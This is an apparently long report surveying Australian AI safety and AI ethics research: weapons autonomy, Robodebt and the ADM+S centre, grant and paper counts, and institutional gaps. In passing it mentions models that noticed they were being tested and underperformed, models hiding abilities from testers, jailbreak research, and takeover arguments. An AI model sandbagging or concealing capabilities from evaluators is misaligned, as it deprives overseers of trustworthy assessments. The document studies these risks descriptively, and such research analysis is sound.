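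One argument for building ethics into weapons is that it could prevent human errors. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's computer had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian signal. Devitt and her colleagues suggest that software that pointed out the conflicting evidence might have changed the captain's mind. They also mention the 2015 American attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Afghanistan, which a weapon able to recognise protected sites might have prevented.

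These examples support machines that warn or refuse, and a ban of the kind Walsh wants would not have to cover them. MinAI could be installed in a missile that a human had aimed. The two camps disagree about weapons that select and attack people without human approval. Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist at UNSW Canberra, examined the usual arguments for prohibition in *Should We Ban Killer Robots?* (2022) and found them unconvincing. Supporters of autonomy add that some defences, such as guns that shoot down incoming missiles, already have to act faster than people can.

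A ban on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. Inspectors can look for a chemical plant, but a software update could turn a remotely operated drone into an autonomous weapon by removing the need for an operator. Walsh argues that bans can work without perfect inspection, and cites the treaty on blinding lasers, which states agreed in 1995 before the weapons were widely used. However, those lasers had limited military use, unlike drones.

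The alternative, a checklist, restrains only the forces that use it, a weakness its Australian supporters discuss less. If Walsh is right that the worst users will be terrorists and dictators, documenting Australian drones well would not restrain those users, and might make the technology more respectable. A treaty would not stop them all either, but it could make components harder to buy and give other governments grounds to act. The most defensible position is probably to prohibit machines that hunt people without approval and to test everything else strictly. Australia has preferred national controls. In 2019 it gave the Geneva talks a paper on its nine-stage system for controlling weapons, from legal rules to a review after use.

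### Who set the question

Defence money clearly shaped what the centre's researchers worked on. According to a brochure from the Defence Science and Technology Group, anyone who joins a Defence research centre must do projects aligned with its stated goals, and this centre's goal was to put autonomous systems into service. The workshop likewise aimed to produce a practical method for Defence's AI projects. None of its 20 topics is whether a type of weapon should exist, and the voting rule would have removed that question anyway because it discarded claims that participants disagreed on.

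This is a weaker claim than saying that the funding determined the conclusions. Defence needs to know which weapons would be unlawful, and the lawyers' work on reviews could stop a project. The Red Cross and Lazar took part in the workshop, and its report discusses machine errors and enemy deception at length. People who think autonomous weapons can never be ethical were also unlikely to apply for this funding, so some of the difference would have appeared without pressure from the funder.

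Opponents of autonomous weapons had support from outside Defence. Sparrow held a university post in philosophy, and Walsh later won a Laureate Fellowship, one of the Australian Research Council's most senior awards. The Defence-funded work covers in detail how to field military autonomous systems but contains little on whether they should be fielded.

### From the defence centre to the safety institute

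Kate Devitt, who now uses the name Kate Conroy, has a doctorate in philosophy from Rutgers University. She was the centre's chief scientist, according to *S. Kate Conroy*, a biography from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. She also led the project behind a later toolkit for responsible AI in Defence. She then worked on AI safety and assurance for the Queensland government and was lead contributor to a national framework for assuring AI in government.

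ABC News (2026), citing two unnamed sources, reported that she had become the first head of the Australian AI Safety Institute in May 2026. The department confirmed her appointment as general manager for AI governance, leading the team setting up the institute. At a Senate hearing soon afterwards, the independent senator David Pocock asked why the government had not announced the appointment. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* put the institute's funding at A$29.9 million over four years, compared with about $120 million a year for its British counterpart.

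Her record suggests that she emphasises procedures, naming who is responsible, and evidence from many people, applied to systems that organisations are about to use. This method had little to offer on models that hide their abilities during tests, a problem the institute may face with the most advanced systems. Colleagues with experience at Google DeepMind may help fill that gap.

Conroy also remains the air force's lead on responsible AI, as a reservist, according to Daily Nous' *Philosopher to Head Australian Government's AI Safety Institute* (2026). The institute has no formal role in overseeing military AI, so the overlap between the two roles matters less than it otherwise would. The 2026 policy assigns outside scrutiny of Defence to parliamentary committees, the auditor-general and the intelligence watchdogs.

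## The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society

The ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S) studies how institutions automate decisions about people and what then happens to them. The standard Australian example is Robodebt, a federal scheme that billed hundreds of thousands of welfare recipients for debts the government had no legal right to claim. For years nobody was held accountable for the scheme, whereas defence policy now makes a named officer accountable for each AI system.

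### Robodebt

Robodebt did not use machine learning. Welfare payments depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services took income totals from the tax office, spread them evenly over the year, and compared the result with what the person had declared. If the two differed, the person had to prove that their declaration was right, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they could not, or never saw the letter asking for proof, the software raised a debt.

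Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed a benefit for the other half. Averaging gives her an income of $1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights. Under a simplified rule that pays $500 a fortnight and takes off 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, she would seem entitled to only $50 in each fortnight out of work. The software would calculate a debt of $450 for each of those 13 fortnights, or $5,850 in total, although she owed nothing.

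The department had been reviewing about 20,000 cases a year, and the automated scheme started that many in a week at its peak. In 2021, a Federal Court judge approving a class-action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The government refunded the money and paid another $112 million, then agreed in 2025 to pay a further $475 million. A royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal" in 2023. The commission's witnesses included the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt notices.

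The software did what its designers intended, so better alignment would not have prevented any of this. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging would need new legislation. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal or change the scheme. Carney is now an associate investigator at ADM+S.

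The education minister announced the centre's award in October 2019, while the Robodebt scheme was still running. Formal approval came on 29 November, two days after the Federal Court declared one woman's debt under the scheme unlawful. The government did not set up the centre in response to Robodebt, and the Australian Research Council's grant record, *ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society* (2019), describes its purpose in general terms. It states that automated decision-making "carries great potential and risks serious failures" in news, transport, social services and health.

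### Seven years of money

The ARC gave RMIT University in Melbourne A$31.8 million for the centre from August 2020 to August 2027. According to UNSW Sydney (2019), universities and partner organisations promised a further $39.3 million in cash and in kind, for a total of $71.1 million. The other participating universities are Melbourne, Monash, Swinburne, Queensland, Queensland University of Technology, Sydney and UNSW. In its 2025 annual report, ADM+S counts 230 members, among them lawyers, sociologists, media researchers and computer scientists, and 108 doctoral students.

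The centre's 20 partner organisations include the Australian Red Cross, the Australian Council of Social Services, the national broadcaster ABC, the telephone company Telstra and Google Australia. Google runs systems that the centre studies. Partners supplied $640,000 of the centre's $7.3 million cash income in 2025, which limits their influence over the centre as a whole, but Telstra pays for one of the larger projects, on internet access in remote Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander communities.

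The centre had $9.9 million in hand at the end of 2025 and was spending slightly more than it received. Its staff had also won $30.6 million in other research income since 2020, nearly as much as the ARC grant. This other income varies from year to year. In *2024 Annual Report released* (2025), the centre announced $14.4 million in new investment, but it secured only $3.5 million in 2025. In 2026, the centre intends to plan for the end of the ARC grant. Two offshoots could continue after the grant ends. The Australian Internet Observatory builds tools for studying online platforms, with money from a national research infrastructure programme. The other is the Centre for AI, Trust and Governance at the University of Sydney, which Weatherall, a chief investigator at ADM+S, co-directs.

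### Data from volunteers

ADM+S asks members of the public to donate what appears on their own screens, because social media advertising is harder for regulators to observe than television advertising. Each person sees a different set of advertisements, most of which vanish after a few seconds, and the records that platforms publish contain little information about who saw what.

| Tool | What the volunteer does | What it can miss |
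|---|---|---|
| Browser plugin | Installs a small program that copies advertisements or search results from web pages | Anything the person sees in a phone app |
| Phone app | Lets it run in the background and record images, text and video on the screen | People unwilling to have their screens recorded |
| Data download | Requests her own file from the platform and passes it on | Whatever the platform leaves out of the file |

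The Australian Ad Observatory began with a plugin for Facebook, through which 1,909 people contributed 328,107 different advertisements in the first phase. The researchers concluded that judging advertisements one by one misses how the system works, because people receive continuing sequences that fit their identity and daily rhythm. A run of beer advertisements every Friday evening could harm somebody who is trying to stop drinking, yet each advertisement would comply with rules that examine only its content.

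The second phase uses the phone app on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. More than 400 people took part in 2025, when the team concentrated on politics, alcohol, gambling, and sexual and reproductive health. Before the federal election that May, the team collected advertisements by outside campaign groups that posed as grassroots movements. In November it gave the health department evidence on advertising for infant and toddler formula.

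Volunteers are not a random sample of Australians, so these collections are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is. They can also miss advertisements that reach few people. Even if the volunteers were a random sample, there would be about a 15 per cent chance that none of the 1,909 saw an advertisement that reached one Australian in 1,000. With 400 volunteers, the chance would be about 67 per cent. Platforms can also obstruct such work, as Facebook did in 2021 when it disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who ran a similar plugin.

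For a sister project, the Australian Search Experience, more than 1,000 volunteers let a plugin collect over 350 million search results over a year from July 2021. The major search engines personalised results for generic queries very little, beyond showing people results for their own area. This counts against the popular idea that search engines isolate each user in a private bubble, but only for identical queries. People with different politics tend to type different questions, so the second phase uses AI to imitate the variety of real queries and compares the results. The team acknowledges that it is hard to check whether a language model's imitation queries resemble those that people type.

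### Tests of generative AI

Much of the centre's recent work concerns generative AI. One concern is that cloned voices can fool bank helplines or grandparents. The Generative Authenticity project built a "test range" where researchers demonstrated attacks on online voice services, including customer assistance and emergency calls, and tried countermeasures. They also tested methods of detecting fake audio. They examined widely used tools that attach a record of origin to pictures or recordings, and found an urgent need for alternatives that put the public interest ahead of corporate control. The team planned to test a benchmark for deepfake detectors in 2026 with WITNESS, a human rights group.

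Another project, GenAISim, would let officials rehearse a policy on simulated people whose behaviour comes from a language model. Its prototype, SOCIA, works in three steps. Take a city that is thinking of cutting bus fares:

1. From a description in ordinary language, SOCIA drafts a plan of who the simulated people are, how they affect one another, what the city can change, and which data would show that the simulation is sound.
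2. It writes the program and adjusts it to match real observations, such as passenger counts.
3. It compares the simulated totals with the real ones, traces any mismatch to a part of the program, changes that part and tests again.

The third step matters because a simulation can reproduce last year's passenger numbers for the wrong reasons and then fail to predict the effect of the new fare. Users at a 2025 workshop asked to see the prompts and a log of each change, which an auditor would also want. There is still little evidence that the method works. The team's plan for 2026 included a benchmark to test whether such simulators match real outcomes or only produce plausible stories.

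In a related experiment, the team treated a conversational agent as having beliefs, desires and intentions. They could reliably extract these from dialogue and steer the agent's behaviour by inserting new ones, but the models did not reliably keep them stable over time. This makes simulations less trustworthy. If a simulated commuter loses the belief that she cannot drive, for example, her responses are a poor guide to how real commuters would react to bus fares. The result also bears on Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument that written goals would make language agents easier to control. Written goals did influence these models, but the drift suggests that an agent would need a reliable record of its goals outside the conversation.

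In 2025 the centre's computer scientists won two contests for systems that look up documents before answering, and came third among more than 250 teams in one part of a Meta contest for wearable AI devices. The Meta entry checked its answers before giving them, to reduce invented facts. This is useful work on reliability, but contest scores are weak evidence of what happens when a hospital or welfare office adopts such a system.

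The centre's survey of internet access, the Australian Digital Inclusion Index, measures who is likely to benefit from AI. In 2025 almost half of Australians had recently used generative AI, with large differences by age and education. About one in five people still faced serious barriers to using digital services at all. The centre's directors expect AI to reflect existing inequalities and sometimes deepen them. Robodebt had already shown how this can happen, because it put the burden of proof on people who then had to deal with a website.

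### What counts as a decision

Part of the centre's legal work concerns a tax case. In 2014 the tax office sent a man named Pintarich a letter offering to settle his debt for a lump sum that appeared to include the interest. He paid, and the office later demanded more interest. An official had typed some details into a computer template but had not read the letter it produced. In 2018 two of three Federal Court judges held that the letter was not a decision, because nobody had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. The third, Duncan Kerr, dissented.

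The ruling could matter a great deal to someone whose claim a welfare chatbot had refused. Courts generally review decisions, so if no official considered her claim, there might be nothing to review. Social security law avoids part of this problem by treating a computer's decision as the department head's own, but it does not require anyone to check that decision. In 2025 Jake Goldenfein, a law researcher at the University of Melbourne, brought Kerr together with academics and public servants through the centre to work out what should count as a decision.

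The royal commission called for a consistent legal framework for automated government decisions. Six of the centre's researchers made a submission when the Attorney-General's Department consulted on one, and at the end of 2025 the centre still listed this reform among the work ahead. A parliamentary committee cited another of the centre's submissions in a report on public sector AI, and six centre members joined the expert group for a Victorian inquiry into AI in the courts.

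Its researchers also follow the automated welfare systems that came after Robodebt. In 2025 the centre held a forum with welfare advocates on the Targeted Compliance Framework, which uses automated steps to penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Three centre members discussed the framework with Deloitte, the consulting firm that had reviewed it for the government. Deloitte later refunded part of its fee after a Sydney academic found invented references in the published review, which was prepared partly with a language model.

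ADM+S counts ten submissions to major inquiries, 50 briefings and 31 citations in policy papers for 2025. These figures measure activity. Most of the citations are to the digital inclusion index, which has had the clearest practical effect. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses it as an indicator, and a version for First Nations people provides the baseline for a national target of equal digital inclusion. It is harder to identify a rule on automated decisions that resulted from the centre's advice.

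The index has also attracted interest abroad. Thailand's broadcasting and telecommunications regulator signed a partnership with the centre, and Malaysian officials have consulted its researchers about an index of their own. The centre's international work on automated decisions has mostly been joint research, including surveys with King's College London and the University of York on public attitudes to "soft law", meaning guidelines and codes that no court enforces.

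### Present harms and the largest risks

ADM+S studies the most capable models mainly as products that people and institutions use. None of its 12 main projects in 2025 aimed to find out whether a model might deceive its testers or escape human control, but some of its members and associates write on related questions. Lazar, whom ADM+S lists as an affiliate, tests moral competence in language models, and the centre's publications include Sparrow's 2025 articles on machines and reasons.

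In a July 2026 article that the centre republished, Weatherall treated AI's present and future dangers as one agenda. After discussing harms that Australians already face, she turned to AI agents that nobody yet knows how to control, and to experiments in which models noticed they were being tested and underperformed. She also cited a United Nations scientific panel's concern about the concentration of power. But the two next steps she called promising, a legal duty of care for online services and action on digital exclusion, mostly address existing harms.

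There is a strong case for starting with the harms that automated systems already cause. Researchers can count the people whom Robodebt billed and check whether a remedy worked. Powerful institutions cause these harms, often to people with little means of fighting back. In 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues argued that an open letter calling for a pause in AI development drew attention away from such people by focusing on hypothetical risks. Research on present harms may also help with more capable systems. Officials who ignored lawyers and a tribunal over debts calculated by simple division would probably ignore an inconvenient safety test, and a tool that collects advertisements from volunteers could be adapted to collect what chatbots tell them.

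The opposing case is that some harms cannot be undone. Robodebt lasted about four years, and Australia could still hold an inquiry and pay people back. Nick Bostrom argued in 2002 that trial and error cannot work for risks to human survival, because nobody would be left to learn from it. Hundreds of researchers and executives, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. On this view, victims, journalists and courts can press for remedies to present harms but not to a future catastrophe, so a field that waits for documented cases would study the worst dangers last.

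The two sides differ most over how likely such a catastrophe is and whether research now would make it less likely. At least one good study has tested the claim that one concern crowds out the other. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, and reported in 2025 that reading about existential risk did not make participants less worried about immediate harms. The study measured public opinion and did not examine research budgets, where funding one subject leaves less money for others.

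The subjects are also less neatly divided than the two sides of the argument. Experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues gave concentration of power, false information and dangerous capabilities similar severity ratings. Social scientists and lawyers are well placed to study the first two. They are much less well placed to find out whether a model is hiding what it can do, which the centre has not tried to do.

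## How much of this work concerns alignment or catastrophic risk

ADM+S is by far the largest of the nine bodies of research, and almost none of its work concerns alignment or catastrophic risk. Most of the smaller groups do much more such work. Australia's overall share therefore depends on whether one measures it by groups, people, papers or dollars, and even more on what counts as AI safety research.

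### Sorting the nine cases

The table classifies each case by its researchers' main question. The third column gives another class that covers a substantial minority of the work.

| Case | Main class | Also | Researchers and money | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of general agents | Alignment and catastrophic risk | None | Hutter and his doctoral students; an ARC grant for part of the work | Proofs about ideal agents; a 2024 textbook |
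| Singular learning theory | Alignment and catastrophic risk | Technical safety | Murfet, Wei and students; Timaeus; an ARC fellowship | Estimates of how complex a network becomes during training |
| Several objectives, and explanation | Alignment and catastrophic risk | Technical safety | Vamplew, Dazeley, Foale and Miller; largely overseas grants | Small agents that limit side effects; experiments on explanation |
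| Shutdown-seeking AI and takeover arguments | Alignment and catastrophic risk | Normative theory | Goldstein, Kirk-Giannini and Robinson; American fellowships | Philosophical papers |
| Risk catalogues and system safety | Split: catastrophic risk at Sunshine Coast, all four classes in the repository | | Salmon, Saeri, Noetel and MIT partners; A$460,522 from the ARC; Coefficient Giving | 1,725 catalogued risks; a survey of 272 experts |
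| Responsible AI engineering | Technical safety | Alignment | Zhu, Lu and about 40 staff in 2025; CSIRO's budget | More than 60 design practices; a question bank |
| Moral and political philosophy | Normative theory | Technical safety | Lazar's lab; at least A$4.5 million promised by ANU; about US$1.5 million from two philanthropic funders | A theory of legitimate power; tests of moral reasoning |
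| Military autonomous systems | Normative theory | Catastrophic risk | Sparrow, Walsh, Liivoja, Galliott; A$5 million from Defence for one programme | Arguments about responsibility; a method for Defence projects |
| Automated decision-making | Ethics and social effects | Technical safety | 230 members; A$31.8 million from the ARC | Data on advertising and search; a digital inclusion index |

Four of the nine cases fall mainly in the first class, and part of a fifth does. The cases show the range of Australian work but are not a random sample, so this share may not hold for the field as a whole. The split by funding is very different, since the ARC's grant to ADM+S is worth 69 times its grant to Salmon's group at the University of the Sunshine Coast.

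The cases also differ in the evidence they can use. Hutter's students prove theorems about agents that nobody can build. Murfet's colleagues measure real networks, though mostly small ones. Researchers can study the court judgments and refunds that followed Robodebt, but the disasters Walsh and Goldstein argue about have not happened.

Most of this work deals with the same problem, in which a machine or an institution pursues something easy to measure instead of what people care about. Everitt's robot followed a faulty sensor, Robodebt relied on yearly averages, and the Defence workshop's matrix measured risk to the project. An alignment specialist and a welfare lawyer would both recognise this problem but would look for different remedies.

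### Counting papers

*AI safety*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that Australia produced 1,186 AI safety articles from 2019 to 2024. This was 2 per cent of the world total and the seventh most of any country. It amounts to about 44 articles per million people, compared with about 35 in the United States. Australia does better still on citations. The last column below shows the share of each country's articles that are highly cited, meaning in the top tenth for their year.

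| Country | Articles, 2019–2024 | Citations per article | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 48.1 | 1,643 | 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 35.5 | 916 | 14% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 32.3 | 264 | 10% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 37.8 | 313 | 13% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 39.8 | 209 | 14% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 50.9 | 230 | 19% |

Australia has the highest average citations per article of the ten countries that publish most. Much of that average comes from 230 highly cited articles, which account for roughly 72 per cent of Australia's citations. An article counts for Australia if at least one of its authors works there, so some of the credit belongs to partners overseas. No Australian university is among the ten organisations that publish most, which suggests that many institutions share the work.

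For these figures, ETO counts research that helps AI systems do their intended jobs with few harmful side effects. This includes alignment, but also explainability, biased data and resistance to malicious inputs. It normally excludes arguments about which moral standards are right, research agendas, most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and much public policy research. ETO's staff labelled sample articles by these rules and built a model to apply them to everything published in English.

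These rules would divide the nine cases oddly. Vamplew's work on agents that avoid side effects would count, and so would much of Data61's engineering. Sparrow's argument against killer robots and Lazar's lectures on legitimate power probably would not, although both concern how AI could wrong people. Goldstein's shutdown-seeking agent would probably count, but his argument about AI wellbeing would not.

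ETO does not break its country figures down by topic, so its data do not show how many of the 1,186 concern alignment. *Still a drop in the bucket*, its analysis of articles up to 2023, warns that ETO's model also produces false positives. The analysis found that even this broad definition takes in only about 2 per cent of AI research worldwide.

### Adversarial robustness at Melbourne

Research on adversarial robustness shows how much the definition matters. An adversarial example is an input altered, often very slightly, to make a model give a wrong answer. Researchers at the University of Melbourne have worked on the problem for years, but none of the nine cases includes them.

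In 2018 Xingjun Ma, James Bailey and colleagues there proposed a method for detecting adversarial images from the pattern of distances between an input and its neighbours inside the network. It beat several rival detectors. The same year, the American researchers Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner showed that the method missed adversarial images that the network classified with high confidence. Many defences of the period failed in similar ways, so some researchers turned to methods with a mathematical guarantee.

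Zhuoqun Huang, Neil Marchant, Benjamin Rubinstein and others at Melbourne, with partners at Carnegie Mellon University, published one such method in 2023. It protects software that decides whether a file is malware, and it works like this:

1. Delete each byte of the file at random, with probability $p$.
2. Ask an ordinary detector to classify what is left.
3. Repeat this many times and take the majority verdict.

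Suppose an attacker replaces $r$ bytes of a malicious file. With probability $p^r$, the random deletions remove all of them, and the detector then sees exactly what it might have seen from the original file. The attacker can affect the verdict only in the remaining runs. If a share $v$ of the runs said "malware" before the change, the share afterwards, $v'$, must satisfy

$$v' \ge v-(1-p^r)$$

If $p$ is 0.995 and the attacker replaces 128 bytes, the share can fall by at most 47 percentage points, so a majority of runs would still call a file malware if 98 per cent did before the attack. Inserting or removing 128 bytes cannot lower the share more than replacing them. Deleting 99.5 per cent of a million-byte file still leaves about 5,000 bytes to examine. On a well-known malware detector, the method achieved a certified accuracy of 91 per cent at 128 bytes, meaning that it classified 91 per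 cent of the test files correctly and could prove that no change of that size would alter the verdict.

With the same $p$, the guarantee covers no change of 139 bytes or more, even if every run agreed before the change. It also applies to a detector with one fixed task, so it does not help with a system that pursues the wrong goal. The work is technical safety research on present systems, judged by the question it answers. ETO's rules would still include it as robustness research, although they would exclude a paper that simply used AI to catch malware.

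### Counting grants

The Australian Research Council (ARC) had 34,963 grants on its public register on 10 November 2026, and its search tool covers projects since 2001. Searching for "AI safety", "alignment", "existential" or "responsible AI" would give a misleading total. According to the ARC's instructions, a search without quotation marks returns every record that contains all the words, and tries to match related forms of them. "Alignment" could therefore return any project that aims to align one thing with another, and "responsible AI" could return an AI project about who is responsible for floods.

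Searching for exact phrases can also miss relevant work. The Australian Research Council's record of Salmon's grant, *Managing the risks posed by Artificial General Intelligence* (2021), warns of "the extinction of the human race" in its summary. The summary contains "existential" but none of the other three terms, so a search for "AI safety" alone would miss it.

Australia's official research classification, which applicants use to label their projects, doesn't show how much work concerns alignment either, because it has no code for it. Since 2020 it has had one code for adversarial machine learning and another for the fairness, accountability, transparency, trust and ethics of computer systems.

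Reading individual awards is slower but more reliable. The seven below have started or won funding since 2020. This sample omits others, such as Wei's fellowship, so it can show how much the share changes with the definition but not what the national share is.

| ARC award | Amount | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Risks of artificial general intelligence (Sunshine Coast) | A$460,522 | Alignment and catastrophic risk |
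| Vulnerabilities in large language models (Sydney) | Up to A$725,800 | Technical safety |
| AI model security and safeguards (University of Technology Sydney) | A$600,674 | Technical safety |
| Legitimate AI, Lazar's fellowship (ANU) | Up to A$1,082,198 | Normative theory |
| Agency and responsibility of artificial agents | A$398,521 | Normative theory |
| Socially responsible insurance (ANU) | A$496,042 | Ethics and social effects |
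| ADM+S (RMIT and partners) | A$31.8 million | Ethics and social effects |

The University of the Sunshine Coast's *Managing AI risks and reducing methane from cows* gives the first figure, which excludes tax. The ARC's record lists A$506,574 with tax. UTS (2026) announced the security project in May. The Sydney figure comes from CivicGraph's *Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLMs*. CivicGraph also lists Lazar's fellowship, *Automatic Authorities*. The award on artificial agents is in ARDC's *Discovery Early Career Researcher Award*, and the insurance project is in the ARC's *Socially Responsible Insurance in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

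| What counts as AI safety | Share of the six smaller awards | Share with ADM+S included |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and catastrophic risk only | 12% | 1.3% |
| The same, plus security and robustness | 47% | 5% |
| The same, plus normative theory | 87% | 9% |

Including work on robustness and security roughly quadruples the share. One debatable classification can also change it a great deal. The Sydney project studies jailbreaking, in which a user tricks a language model into giving harmful answers. It looks like a security project, but a jailbreak could also help somebody make a pathogen. Moving the Sydney award to the first class would raise the narrow share of the six smaller awards from 12 to 32 per cent.

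Some awards are hard to classify. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Among Recent Discovery Grant Winners* (2025) describes a project on explaining AI decisions led by Samuel Baron, a philosopher at Melbourne. ETO would probably count the project's results as safety research because they concern explanation. The Australian Research Council's *Responsible Urban Innovation with Local Government Artificial Intelligence* is more clearly about social effects. Research on social effects continues to receive new funding, and ADM+S Centre's *ADM+S researchers secure ARC Discovery Project funding for 2026* (2025) lists nine new projects that involve its members.

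### Contribution abroad

Australia's influence abroad has come mainly through ideas and people. Conitzer's proof about safety valves builds on Goldstein and Robinson's shutdown-seeking agent, and researchers in many countries still argue with Sparrow about responsibility and cite Miller on explanation. ANU deserves some credit for training Leike and Everitt, though most of their influence came after they left for companies overseas. Because of these moves, a count of people now working in Australia understates what Australian universities have contributed to alignment.

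The clearest example of a tool is the AI Risk Repository, for which the University of Queensland shares credit with MIT. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it among its sources, alongside frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's safety institute. The consensus came out of a meeting of more than 100 people from 11 countries in April 2025.

Australians have had only modest roles on the international bodies. Jiajun Liu of CSIRO is the only contributor to the 2025 consensus with an Australian affiliation. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann and colleagues, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, none with an Australian affiliation, although a few have no affiliation listed.

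Australia has had a firmer place in the International AI Safety Report. Governments nominate the members of its expert advisory panel. Bronwyn Fox, who has served as CSIRO's chief scientist, represented Australia for the first edition, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2025* (2025). In July 2025 the British government's membership list showed Australia's seat as awaiting a nomination. Liming Zhu of Data61 held the seat by that November, when the department published its *Second key update* (2025), and kept it for the 2026 edition.

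Panel members had limited influence, because the panel gave only technical feedback and the writing team had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Nobody on that team or among its senior advisers lists an Australian affiliation, though the advisers include Conitzer and the writers include Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a former ANU research fellow now at Carnegie Mellon. At least four Australian organisations reviewed drafts, none of them a university: the Gradient Institute, Good Ancestors Policy, Old Ways New and Harmony Intelligence.

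The federal government has recently begun to pay for alignment research abroad as well. The UK AI Security Institute lists Australia's AI Safety Institute among the backers of its Alignment Project but does not state how much Australia contributed.

### A small share, or a bad division?

On one reading of these figures, alignment and catastrophic risk are a minor part of Australian AI research. Strictly defined, they receive only a small part of the ARC money counted above. The only award in the sample that names extinction ended in 2023. Few university researchers in Australia study whether a model is hiding an ability, so a ranking of seventh in the world for AI safety papers would mislead a government that needed that expertise. Robustness research is valuable, but a proof that 128 altered bytes cannot fool a malware detector does not show how a capable agent will behave when it is unmonitored.

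The other reading is that the division misdescribes the field. Attackers, careless companies and misaligned models can all cause a disaster, and research that guards against one of these often guards against the others. Casper, Mindermann and their colleagues took this view in the 2026 consensus. They added societal resilience, society's ability to withstand failures and misuse, as a fourth area of AI safety research because the growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include the sexual abuse of children, the mental health of chatbot users and loss of control. Work like ADM+S's fits this programme well.

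International reports differ on which risks they include. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 International AI Safety Report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. Research on a biased welfare chatbot, for example, fell within the scope of the 2025 edition but mostly outside that of the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition still covers jobs and human autonomy.

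Funders do not follow the division closely either. The Survival and Flourishing Fund funded AI safety work at Lazar's lab, which mostly does philosophy. The Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Moral Skill and Artificial Intelligence* describes another of his projects, which studies whether people lose moral skill when machines take over moral decisions. This question concerns social effects, but it also matters to any plan that relies on people to oversee powerful systems.

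The second reading is right that people and methods often cross the boundaries. It is less convincing about research questions, because someone still has to study whether a model is deceiving its testers, and research on advertising or insurance will not answer that. A broad definition of AI safety is reasonable as long as nobody uses the total to claim that Australia has specialists in every part of the field. Salmon's career supports both readings, since he applied methods from accident research to artificial general intelligence, but did so with a grant specifically for work on artificial general intelligence.

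## Why few Australian universities have an alignment group

Salmon's grant for work on artificial general intelligence ended in 2023, and in July 2026 he was due to start at the Australian AI Safety Institute. Much of the alignment research in Australian universities has similarly relied on one or two people and a few years of funding, so it can end quickly when someone leaves.

### The groups that exist

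The number of Australian universities with an alignment group depends on what counts as a group. Vamplew, Dazeley and their colleagues have worked on alignment at Federation and Deakin for years, but their collective is informal. At Monash, Wei studies singular learning theory in the Department of Econometrics and Business Statistics.

Monash also has a project with alignment in its title, "Trustworthy Generative AI: Towards Safe and Aligned Foundation Models". Dinh Phung of the Faculty of Information Technology leads it, and the Department of Defence funds it. One of its chief investigators, on their website, puts the grant at A$800,000 and lists its topics as certification, alignment, multimodality (models that handle images or sound as well as text) and personalisation (tuananhbui89, 2025). In an earlier post, the same investigator described a three-year Defence project on generative models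 as the faculty's first major grant on generative AI (tuananhbui89, 2024). If both posts describe the same grant, it comes to about A$270,000 a year, roughly the cost of two junior researchers.

None of these is a permanent centre, and none of the nine cases includes a chair or doctoral programme named for alignment. The Sydney programme on the mathematics of AI safety lasted six weeks. In 2023 Timaeus announced that it hoped to pilot a course called "Mathematical Methods in AI Safety" at the University of Melbourne in late 2024, but Murfet, the obvious person to teach it, left the university a few months after the planned pilot date.

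There may well be other groups. Australia's research classification has no code for alignment, so a lecturer with two doctoral students could work on it for years without appearing in any national count. The existing work has rarely led to permanent posts, and that needs explaining.

### Research grants

The ARC's funding model is a likely reason. Its main schemes are open to almost every subject outside medicine, so alignment proposals compete with proposals from all those fields. In the 2026 Discovery round, Monash's IT faculty won a little over A$2 million for projects ranging from education to security, according to Monash University's *Monash’s Faculty of IT receives $2M+ in 2026 round*. Phung's single Defence grant was worth almost two-fifths of that, so a Monash researcher who wanted to work on aligned models had good reason to apply to Defence first.

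The ARC's referees, however, show no sign of rejecting the subject. The council paid for part of Everitt's work on corrupted rewards, and it gave fellowships to Wei and Lazar and a project grant to Salmon. But a fellowship supports one person for a few years, and the university then decides whether to continue the work. A Centre of Excellence lasts long enough to build up a field, as ADM+S has done for automated decisions. A bid for one needs senior researchers at several universities, though, and alignment has few left in Australia, so the shortage partly perpetuates itself.

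Canada has reserved money for the subject. The Canadian AI Safety Institute has a research programme run by CIFAR, a research organisation supported by the federal government and two provinces. The programme has sixteen projects, including four new ones on alignment (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Each of the four gets C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year, plus computing and expert help. Three of the four leaders hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which Canada introduced in 2017 to attract and keep AI researchers. Australia has no similar scheme on that scale.

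Canada has done better than Australia at setting up projects explicitly labelled as alignment, but on ETO's broad count it produced fewer AI safety articles per million people, about 36 against Australia's 44.

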